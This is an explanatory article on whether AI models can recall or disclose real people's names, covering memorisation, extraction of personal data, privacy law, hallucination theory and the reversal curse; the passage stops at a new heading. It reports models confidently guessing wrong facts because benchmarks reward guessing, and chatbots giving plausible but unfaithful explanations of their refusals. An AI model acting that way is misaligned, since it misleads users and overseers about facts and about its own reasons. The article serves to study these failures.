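# Whether AI models can recall or disclose real people's names, and what privacy law requires

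## What happens when a chatbot is asked for a name

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Companies collect much of that training text from the public web with automated tools, a practice known as web scraping. The text includes many people's names, along with their jobs, addresses, phone numbers and court cases. A model trained on it can therefore produce real people's names and statements about them, and privacy law can apply whether the statements are true or false.

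In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot who was town clerk of Tarnmouth, a small coastal town, in 1994. The correct answer is Maren Tolliver. The chatbot may give her name, or it may give a wrong one, such as Colin Thorsby, in an equally confident tone. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. The chatbot may also reply that it does not know, which is called abstention, or refuse, saying that it does not share information about private individuals. Finally, software outside the model may cut the reply off partway through.

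### From the question to the reply

The names a model can produce depend first on what its developer included in the training data. In a document on its privacy practices, OpenAI says it leaves out websites that mainly aggregate personal data, removes duplicate content, and runs a tool that detects and masks personal details in the remaining text. Detecting and removing or replacing such details before training is called scrubbing. If Tolliver's name appeared only on a site the developer excluded, or if the tool masked it, the model could not have learned it in training. The answer may then be "I don't know" or a wrong guess, but it is unlikely to be the right name unless the model gets the name from another source.

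Software first splits the question into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, using its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Because a sentence usually has several plausible continuations, the choice involves some randomness, and the same question can get different answers, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*.

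The model produces a name one token at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that the tokens of Tolliver's name are "Mar", "en", "Toll" and "iver", and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, each based on the question and the tokens already written. The probability of the full name is the product of the four, or 2.7 per cent. After "Mar", the token "garet" may well be more likely than "en", because Margaret is a much more common name. If the model picks "garet", it will name someone who never worked in Tarnmouth. The model does not look up a list of town clerks at any step. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, so the model can produce it instead of a name. How often it does so depends on how the developer trained it.

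As part of that training, OpenAI teaches its models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses and contact details, according to its consumer privacy page. The underlying rule is in the October 2025 version of the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) bars the assistant from giving out a person's private or sensitive details when a user asks for them, including details that anyone could find on the web. For public figures, the assistant should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In the document's example, the assistant should give out the Toronto mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal mobile number. Refusing to give the office number is also considered an error.

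By that rule, the chatbot should give Tolliver's name, because she holds a public post, but not her home address. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The rule is an aim, however, and the company concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully behave as the document prescribes. Even after refusal training, a model can therefore withhold harmless information or disclose private information.

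Refusals can also come from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Anthropic publishes its own, and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes an instruction to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. A chatbot with this instruction could refuse to write a comic sketch about a serving minister for reasons unrelated to private details.

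ChatGPT may search the web and cite what it finds, depending on the question, and OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lists this as one way personal information gets into a reply. In Claude, users can switch search on and off. When a search runs, the chatbot adds the retrieved text to the text the model is continuing, so the model can copy Tolliver's name from the council's website even if it never learned it. The search can also introduce an error if it returns an outdated page or a page about the clerk of a different town. With search off, the same chatbot may only be able to guess or decline to answer.

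The last step is the output filter, software that checks the model's text and can stop or change it before the user sees it. If the text appears on the screen as the model produces it, the user can see a late intervention. In 2024, ChatGPT abandoned an answer involving the name "David Mayer" partway, removed the text and showed an error message, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Because a filter acts on the words themselves, it can block a correct answer or a name that a different person shares.

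Several of these stages can produce the same outcome, so the reply alone seldom reveals the cause.

| What the user sees | What can have caused it |
|---|---|
| The right name | The model learned it in training; a web search supplied it; the user's own prompt contained it; a guess was correct |
| A wrong name | The weights gave a commoner name a higher probability; the random choice of a token led elsewhere; a web search returned a mistaken or irrelevant page |
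| "I don't know" | The training data lacked the name, or the developer had removed it; training made abstention likelier than a guess; a search found nothing |
| A refusal | Refusal training; an instruction in the system prompt |
| A reply that breaks off | An output filter |

### Asking the chatbot for its reasons

A user who gets a refusal or a broken-off reply will often ask the chatbot why. The chatbot generates its explanation token by token, like any other output, and the explanation may be accurate or merely sound likely. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, uses established terms for this difference. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that led to the output, while a plausible one sounds reasonable to a human reader. "I withheld the name to protect her privacy" is plausible after almost any failure to name someone, and a chatbot could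 say it when the true cause was that the name never appeared in its training data.

A chatbot has more difficulty explaining why a name was blocked when the cause is a filter, because the filter is outside the model. The system people use also includes layers such as monitoring and policy enforcement, and OpenAI notes that the model rarely has information about "what safeguards exist outside the model". The Deccan Herald reported that when ChatGPT was asked why it had been unable to produce the blocked name, it answered that it wasn't sure. It could not properly have said much more. A developer may also want the model to withhold some reasons. When Claude declines a request for reasons of child safety, Anthropic instructs it to state the principle but not which cues led to the refusal, because explaining the boundary would help people get around it. That instruction doesn't cover names, but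 it shows that a partial explanation can be deliberate.

A model may still have some information about its own behaviour. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) treats a model's ability to predict its refusals as measurable. But a correct prediction doesn't show why the model refuses, and a model could not predict the effect of a filter it has no trace of. Better evidence comes from the developer's records, or from asking the same model the same question with the search or the filter removed.

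### Memorisation, and what does not count as memorisation

OpenAI says its models do not store copies of their training data, and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain a subject after long study without reciting the books. It also lists removing duplicates as a way to reduce the risk of repeating training data. The campaign group Privacy International calls such repetition "regurgitation" in *Large language models and data protection*. The two descriptions are compatible because a model's weights contain no readable file of sentences, but training can set the weights so that the model reproduces a particular sentence when given the right opening. Memorisation, in this sense, is a model's retention of specific training content that it can later reproduce, as opposed to general patterns such as how English surnames look.

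Personally identifiable information (PII) includes names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) define three forms of PII memorization in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* Suppose the training data included a page of council minutes ending "for enquiries contact the town clerk, Maren Tolliver, telephone 555 0142".

- **Verbatim memorisation:** the model receives the exact words that stood before the number on that page and continues with the number.
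- **Associative memorisation:** the model receives a prompt that a tester has written, such as "The phone number of Maren Tolliver is", and produces the number from her name, without the original passage.
- **Extractable memorisation:** the model receives a general request, such as one for a list of phone numbers, with no mention of Tolliver or Tarnmouth, and her number is among those it produces.

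"Extraction" alone means getting a trained model to output content from its training data by any method. The forms carry different risks. A person can exploit verbatim memorisation only if they already have the surrounding text, and someone who has the council minutes probably has the number too. Anyone who knows a name can exploit associative memorisation, so it is the more likely concern for a person with a hostile neighbour or a former partner. A general request requires no prior knowledge, but the person asking cannot choose whose details come out and may be unable to tell a real number from an invented one.

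Answering the question about the town clerk requires going from a description to a name, while giving Tolliver's phone number requires going from a name to a detail. Both depend on linking facts about one person, but they are separate abilities, so testing one does not show whether a chatbot has the other. The risks also differ. Going from a description to a name can identify someone who was anonymous, such as whoever wrote an unsigned complaint, whereas going from a name to personal details can help a stranger find where someone lives.

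When a chatbot repeats a name from the prompt, that is not evidence that the model has learned anything about the person. For example, it can include Tolliver's name in a summary of a letter she signed because the user pasted in the letter. OpenAI allows this kind of reworking even for sensitive text, as long as the output uses only what the user supplied. Its reasoning is that the user already has the content.

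Between pure repetition and pure recall there is a good deal of middle ground. A prompt may contain part of the answer, and such a part is known as a cue. Luo and colleagues measure it by finding the longest unbroken string of characters that the prompt and the target detail share, then dividing its length by the length of the detail:

c = length of longest shared string ÷ length of detail

The result, c, runs from 0, where the prompt contains none of the answer, to 1, where it contains all of it. If the prompt includes the council's fax number, 555 0143, and the target is Tolliver's number, 555 0142, the two share six consecutive digits out of seven, so c is about 0.86. (This is the plain formula; the measure has special versions for phone numbers and email addresses.) A model that completes Tolliver's number from this prompt needs to recall very little. Email addresses can also be guessed,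 because many organisations build them from employees' names, and a model that has learned the common formats can assemble a correct address for someone it has never encountered. A correct address therefore does not by itself show that the model memorised it, although the person who receives an unwanted message is affected the same way in either case.

### Legal terms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects personal data, which means any information, true or false, relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This is much broader than PII. A name or phone number identifies someone directly, but information also qualifies if someone could link it to a person by means reasonably likely to be used, according to *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines are a draft from the European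 Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national privacy regulators, which took comments on them until 30 October 2026. "The town clerk of Tarnmouth in 1994" can therefore be personal data about Tolliver even without her name. If Colin Thorsby is a real resident of the town, the chatbot's false statement that he held the post can be personal data about him. It is harder to determine whether a trained model's weights contain personal data before anyone asks it anything.

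The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it bears the main legal responsibility. A chatbot may involve more than one controller. If a developer trains a model on data that another firm had already scraped, the EDPB regards each, in principle, as responsible for its own processing. But a firm that scrapes the web on a developer's documented instructions may be only a processor, with the developer as controller.

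Controllers must keep personal data accurate for the purpose it serves, and individuals can ask them to correct errors. The EDPB says that if a model on the market is expected to output personal data, that output should also comply with the accuracy principle. On this reading, the chatbot's mistake about Thorsby is a legal matter as well as a technical one.

People have a right to erasure, which means having their personal data deleted in certain circumstances, and a right to object to its processing, but neither right is absolute. When someone asks OpenAI to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's replies, the company weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as the person's public role and the age and accuracy of the information. It judges accuracy from the material submitted with the request and does not investigate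 disputed facts, so Thorsby would have to provide evidence that he was never town clerk.

Even when a request of this kind succeeds, the person is promised only that the information will stop appearing in replies. The EDPB acknowledges that, with current techniques, developers cannot easily remove personal data from a model after training. For especially sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, its draft lists output filters among the measures a developer should take. It also mentions unlearning as a possible longer-term remedy, which means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data.

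## Why theory predicts errors about rarely mentioned people

A model can work out some facts from a rule, but it has to learn others one at a time. With enough arithmetic in its training data, it can add two numbers that never appeared together in that data, but it has no rule for working out Maren Tolliver's birthday from her name. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls facts that follow from a rule "systematic" and facts that do not "arbitrary". Much of what identifies a private person, such as a birthday, a phone number or a job held in 1994, is arbitrary.

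In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training leads models to make errors about rarely mentioned people even if every statement in the training data is true. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their opening example is Adam Kalai's birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for the date and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

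The argument covers both phases of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. In post-training, the developer turns that model into a chatbot that follows instructions and, ideally, indicates when it lacks information.

### The singleton bound

The theorem about pretraining assumes a simplified world. Each question, such as "When was Maren Tolliver born?", has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of plausible ones, and no answer gives a clue to any other. Each fact can be written in only one way. The training data consist of N examples, each a question with either its true answer or "I don't know". The model is then given questions from the same source.

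A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, s, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the model's rate of false answers then satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term accounts for randomness in which examples ended up in the training data, and it shrinks as N grows.

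The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. For a language model, δ is the difference between the share of its output made up of answers it gives a probability above 1/W and the share of the real text made up of those answers. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the two shares differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so training would push them in that direction.

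Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are singletons. Then s is 0.2, and the rule of thumb gives an error rate of at least 20 per cent. The full formula gives no useful minimum for a dataset this small, because it subtracts a third term of about 2.4. With 100 million statements and 20 million singletons, the formula gives a minimum of 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 per cent, less δ.

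N counts statements, not distinct facts. If the data held 1,000 distinct birthdays, 200 of them mentioned once and the other 800 mentioned five times each, there would be 4,200 statements and s would be below 5 per cent. The error rate is an average over questions that mention each person as often as the training data do, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate than s suggests.

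### How the proof works

The proof begins with Good–Turing estimation, a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If one statement is removed at random from the training data, the remaining data lacks that fact exactly when the statement was a singleton. The singleton rate therefore approximates the chance that a new statement from the same source concerns a fact the data never contained. In the example, about 20 per cent of new questions would be about people whose birthdays the model has never encountered.

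Training provides no information about those birthdays, so the correct dates might as well be drawn at random after it ends. Suppose a test must label proposed dates true or false, when half are true and half are random wrong dates. Its labels for the missing birthdays can be no more accurate than chance, so it mislabels half of that 20 per cent, or 10 per cent of all cases.

A language model can serve as such a test if one counts an answer as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/W. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false answers is at least about twice the test's error rate, which brings the 10 per cent back to 20. There are two ways for the test to fail:

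- **It accepts a wrong date.** The model then gives that date a probability above 1/W, while the date makes up only 1/(2W) of the test cases for that question. The model therefore produces the false answer at least twice as often as the test meets it.
- **It rejects the right date.** A calibrated model has to spend about as much probability on low-rated answers as real text does. At most 2/W of that can go to the two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the rest goes to wrong dates.

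The guaranteed errors are therefore about facts missing from the training data, and the number of singletons only indicates how many such facts there are. The paper describes a calibrated model that remembers every answer in its training data, including singletons. On questions the data never answered, the model abstains as often as real text does and otherwise guesses at random, and its error rate is close to s. Kalai and Vempala used a similar construction in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to show that a much higher general bound is impossible. The theorem does not imply that a model will get Tolliver's name wrong if it appears on only one page of council minutes. Experiments on repetition address the separate question of whether one mention is enough for a real model.

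### Always answering, or abstaining

A model that answers every question cannot avoid these errors. Of 1,000 new birthday questions, about 200 would concern facts the model does not have. If it guessed among 365 dates, it would get one of the 200 right about half the time, leaving about 199 false answers. Better calibration would not help, because the model would still lack the information.

A model that gave the 800 birthdays it had learned and answered "I don't know" to the other 200 questions would make no false statements. The theorem allows this because the model is badly calibrated against its training data. It abstains where real text would give a date, so δ rises to about 0.2 and cancels s. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable because models can abstain.

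The bound therefore applies to pretrained models and does not directly limit a finished chatbot. Post-training can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some replies over others, could in principle reward a model for abstaining, so the bound alone does not explain why chatbots still guess.

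### Why grading can reward a guess

According to the paper, that reason lies in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A guess at Tolliver's birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Of ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing factual errors.

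*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is three points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2.

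The 2026 paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models in late 2025. As a safeguard, each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who followed accuracy rankings would have had reason to drop the safeguard. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised all four scores. At stated penalties of three and nine points, every model without the safeguard scored below the zero that a program would get by always replying "I don't know".

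The experiment shows that the choice of score can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from benchmarks. OpenAI's guidance already ranks no answer above a wrong one, and a developer can penalise errors in training regardless of what public rankings reward. There is some direct evidence that such incentives work. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Reward models, the programs that score replies during training, also encourage invented detail if they give higher scores to long and confident replies, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

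### How far the bound applies to real people

Facts about people are not entirely random. A surname can suggest a country, and a forename can suggest a decade of birth. These patterns improve a guess but rarely narrow the options to one. They also weaken the formal guarantee, which depends on there being many plausible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question, such as whether Colin Thorsby was town clerk, has only one wrong answer, so W is 1, the second term is 2 and the formula guarantees nothing.

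Kalai and colleagues point out that chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, even though these tend to be mentioned in many places and so should have a low singleton rate. This is consistent with a lower bound, since other causes can add errors above it. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. If so, frequent mention does not guarantee a correct answer about a person either.

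Vempala described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Miao and Kearns tested the earlier version of the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by examining how the error rate varies with the singleton rate and calibration. According to the 2026 paper, Miao and Kearns's results largely support the predicted relationship.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, challenge the claim that models can avoid these errors by abstaining. To abstain at the right times, a model must distinguish what it has learned from what it has not, and that takes memory. Guo and Li assume that the training data are perfect and that the model may treat everything it has not seen as false. They prove that when memory is limited, the best strategy under a standard measure of prediction error is to recall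 every fact and give some falsehoods the same high confidence. Forgetting some facts, or being unsure about everything, would use the memory less efficiently.

By their formula, a memory that accepts every true fact and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of false ones needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, or about 10 bits for one error in 1,000. Suppose a model used a memory with that error rate to check all 365 possible birthdays of a person it had never encountered. It would accept at least one date about 31 per cent of the time, and would answer when it should abstain. Reducing this to 0.04 per cent would take about 20 bits per fact. Whether a model can use that many bits depends on how much it can store.

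### How much room names take up

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small models can store by training them on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The researchers knew how many bits each dataset contained, and calculated how much the trained model shortened a description of the data. As they enlarged the datasets, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one number in the model's weights).

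Other studies give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts that each model was trained on 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data approach in a different setting and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

These figures allow a rough estimate for ten million people. Storing a birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and storing a random ten-digit phone number takes about 33. The model must also store whom each detail belongs to. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) gives a formula for the number of bits this takes. If a million forenames and a million surnames make a trillion possible full names, recording which ten million belong to these people takes about 18 bits per name. The table compares the totals with the capacity of a model with eight billion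 parameters.

| Detail linked to each of ten million names | Bits needed, names included | Share of capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | At 2 bits | At 0.8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 266 million | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Ten-digit phone number | 513 million | 1.8% | 3.2% | 8.0% |

Even at the lowest figure, the phone numbers fit into less than a tenth of the model. This estimate assumes efficient storage and extrapolates from much smaller models. Morris and colleagues used models with at most 20 million parameters in their random-data tests, and they warn that their results may not carry over to other training setups. Even if the estimate of the model's capacity were several times too high, phone numbers for ten million names would still fit. The model could not store a number for everyone, because phone numbers for eight billion people would take about 266 billion bits, roughly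 nine times its capacity at the highest figure.

### Lack of room or lack of repetition

The details of ten million people would have to share the model's capacity with everything else it learns from the training data. Morris and colleagues cite a model with eight billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 3.6 gigabytes, around one two-thousandth of the size of that text. Guo and Li argue that the space left for arbitrary facts is much smaller still, because training favours grammar and other general patterns, which improve predictions across far more text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

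Wang and colleagues give a bound on errors with one part for each cause. The first part covers facts missing from the training data, which the model can only guess. The second covers facts that were in the data but that the model had too little memory to store accurately. With enough memory, the second part disappears, and for 800 birthdays in the training data and 200 outside it, the bound gives the same 199 errors in 1,000 questions as before. To test the effect of memory, they trained a small set of weights added to an existing model, Qwen3-8B, on invented facts. Errors on these facts rose as the number of facts grew, and with a larger set of added weights, the rise began at a higher number of facts. A model can therefore make errors about facts in its training data because it lacks the memory to store them, at least when the available memory is small.

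For ten million names in a model of eight billion parameters, lack of repetition is a more likely cause of errors than lack of capacity. The names would fit, but storing a fact that appears once does little to improve the model's overall predictions, so training only weakly favors storing it. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter only after training on each fact 1,000 times. The two causes are connected because repetition helps determine which facts a model stores when capacity is limited.

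However, factors other than repetition also affect memorisation. Morris and colleagues trained a model on deduplicated English web text and found that it memorised passages with rare words most strongly. It could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token. An unusual name might therefore be easier to memorise than a common one. But the study used small models, and training can use a passage many times even if it appears only once in the dataset.

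### What the theory leaves out

The singleton bound assumes one fixed way to ask about and state each fact. But a model may have stored that Maren Tolliver was town clerk and still fail to name her when a question describes the post and asks who held it. Neither the bound nor the capacity estimates cover this retrieval failure.

The theory also sorts replies into correct answers, errors and abstentions. Declining to answer in order to protect someone's privacy would count as an abstention, even if the model had the answer. An output filter that removes a correct name acts after the process the theorem describes. All errors count equally, so a wrong birthday counts the same as a false criminal accusation.

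Guo and Li note that a model with web search is no longer limited by its memory. The argument about grading still holds, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards a guess even when a search for Tolliver finds nothing useful.

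## Experiments on how models store and retrieve names

To study why a model may fail to retrieve a name it has stored, researchers need to know exactly what was in its training data, which is rarely possible with text from the web. Some therefore invent people, generate biographies of them and train small models on those biographies. Others compare existing models' answers with counts of relevant documents in the training data, or examine a model's internal activity as it answers.

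### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li made up 100,000 people for the part of *Physics of Language Models* on storing and extracting knowledge. Each had a unique name and six details: birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. A program wrote six-sentence biographies, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained a small model on the biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had been trained on without any questions.

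With one biography per person, the model averaged 9.7 per cent on the test, although it could continue the biographies almost perfectly. A larger model did little better, even after 1,350 passes through the same text. A model can therefore have near-perfect verbatim memorisation of a text about someone and almost no associative memorisation of the facts in it. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and a different sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. Five wordings in a fixed sentence order gave 41 per cent, and the same sentences in five different orders gave 70 per cent.

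To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each person's details from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly almost 100 per cent of the time at the word just before the employer, but only about 2 per cent of the time at earlier points. The model had linked the employer to the earlier text, including details such as the birth date and university, which a question about the employer doesn't contain. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier almost always predicted the six details correctly before any of them had appeared. The variation had led the model to link each detail to the person's name.

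Few private people have five biographies, but Allen-Zhu and Li also found that text about well-documented people makes facts about others easier to retrieve. They added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although that group's text had not changed. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the celebrity biographies had to resemble the others in form. The web contains a lot of varied text about famous people, so a model trained on it may be able to use a single description of Tolliver, even though such a description would have been useless in the simplest version of the experiment.

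### How many times a fact must appear

In these experiments, "one biography" means a single wording, which is repeated hundreds of times in training. The part of *Physics of Language Models* on capacity measures the effect of repetition. Models stored half as much per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, in any wording, as after 1,000.

Those models were trained only on biographies. When the researchers added seven tokens of "junk" for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was still a factor of 1.3 below what it had been with 100 exposures and no junk. Marking the start of every useful document, much as a domain name marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. The source of a page may therefore affect whether a model stores the names on it.

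Real training data are closer to the mixed case. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. Training with four-bit numbers, which saves computing power, made the models learn rare facts more slowly. Developers could miss this if they looked only at the loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Two models trained on the same pages may therefore differ in which obscure people they can name.

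None of this gives a fixed number of mentions above which a model learns a name. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts during training and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised the probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. By this account, one mention of Tolliver would usually have only a weak effect, although a model can sometimes reproduce a distinctive passage after very little exposure.

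Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model with 44 million parameters throughout its training on invented biographies. To rule out verbatim memorisation, they tested it on wordings that it had not encountered for that person. Learning had three phases:

1. The model quickly learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common.
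2. Its performance then stayed level for a long time. It was as good as a model could be without information about any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. Finally, it began to link individuals to their details.

During the plateau, the model developed the internal connections needed for retrieval. Earlier studies had found that a model first combines the tokens of a name into one representation at the name's last token. Its middle layers use that representation somewhat like a database key, and a later layer selects the relevant detail. Attention patterns determine how information moves between tokens. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau.

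In the third phase, as soon as this small model began to learn details about people in its training data, as a side effect it also began to give confident, wrong details about people who were not in the data. Its average confidence was lower for these people than for those it had learned, so its confidence still gave some indication of whether a person was unfamiliar.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new individuals, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. The model was tiny and trained only on biographies, so the effect may differ in size in commercial chatbots. But the result fits the experience of developers, who seldom use fine-tuning to add facts.

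### The reversal curse

In experiments with invented biographies, the text usually begins with a name, and the test asks for a detail about that person. The question about the town clerk instead gives a detail and asks for the name. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

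The researchers invented two groups of celebrities, including a film director called Daphne Barrington, and wrote 30 facts for each group. Sentences about one group always put the name before the description, while sentences about the other always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2020, on these sentences and tested whether it could give the description when asked about the name, and the name when given the description.

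| Order in the training text | Correct when asked for the name | Correct when asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score for descriptions (50 per cent) was lower than the score for names (96.7 per cent) partly because the researchers required an exact match, which is easier to achieve for a name. After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model was given the description and assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Changing the model size, adding more data and including examples of people described in both orders did not help. But models can easily reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt, so a chatbot that finds the right page through a web search can avoid the problem.

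*Physics of Language Models* reports the same failure in models trained from scratch. In the easiest version of the test, the question listed all six details of an invented person and asked only for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the training data had five varied biographies per person with the full name in every sentence. It improved only when the training text gave details before the name.

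This happens because a model learns to predict each token only from those before it. The sentence "Maren Tolliver was town clerk of Tarnmouth" trains a model to predict the job from the name, but not the name from the job. Council minutes that refer to "the town clerk, Maren Tolliver" do train it to predict the name from the job. A model that learned from the minutes would therefore have a better chance of answering the question than one that learned from a staff directory listing people by name, even if both sources contained the same fact.

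Berglund and colleagues tested the reversal curse on real people by asking GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It was right 79 per cent of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it succeeded in 33 per cent of cases, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not identify Cruise as her son when given her name.

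OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals, which might explain some of those failures. The researchers also tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found the same imbalance, but they could not inspect the training data and called this evidence tentative. The parents are also much less famous than their children, so the harder question gives the model a name it has encountered less often. The tests with invented celebrities are better evidence for the curse itself, though those with real ones give an idea of its practical effect.

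A model's failure to reverse a fact could come from not understanding how "parent of" relates to "child of", or from the word order in its training data. A later controlled experiment in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated these explanations and traced the failure to word order. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was almost identical. Some apparent failures are correct behaviour because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inference. For example, Tolliver was a town clerk, but so were many other people.

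Developers can reduce the problem by changing how they train models. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data of a one-billion-parameter model and raised its performance on reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent. However, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that successful methods make the model predict the name itself during training, and that the model appears to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact it can use in either direction.

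Golovneva and colleagues say the reversal curse persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things come up constantly and most come up rarely. Text about a head of state contains both orders, name before description and description before name, many times over. A private person may appear in only one, so the curse should matter most for the people whose names are already hardest to retrieve. It gives them little dependable privacy, though, because one page with the description first may be enough to teach a model to get from the description to the name.

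### Counting the documents about a person

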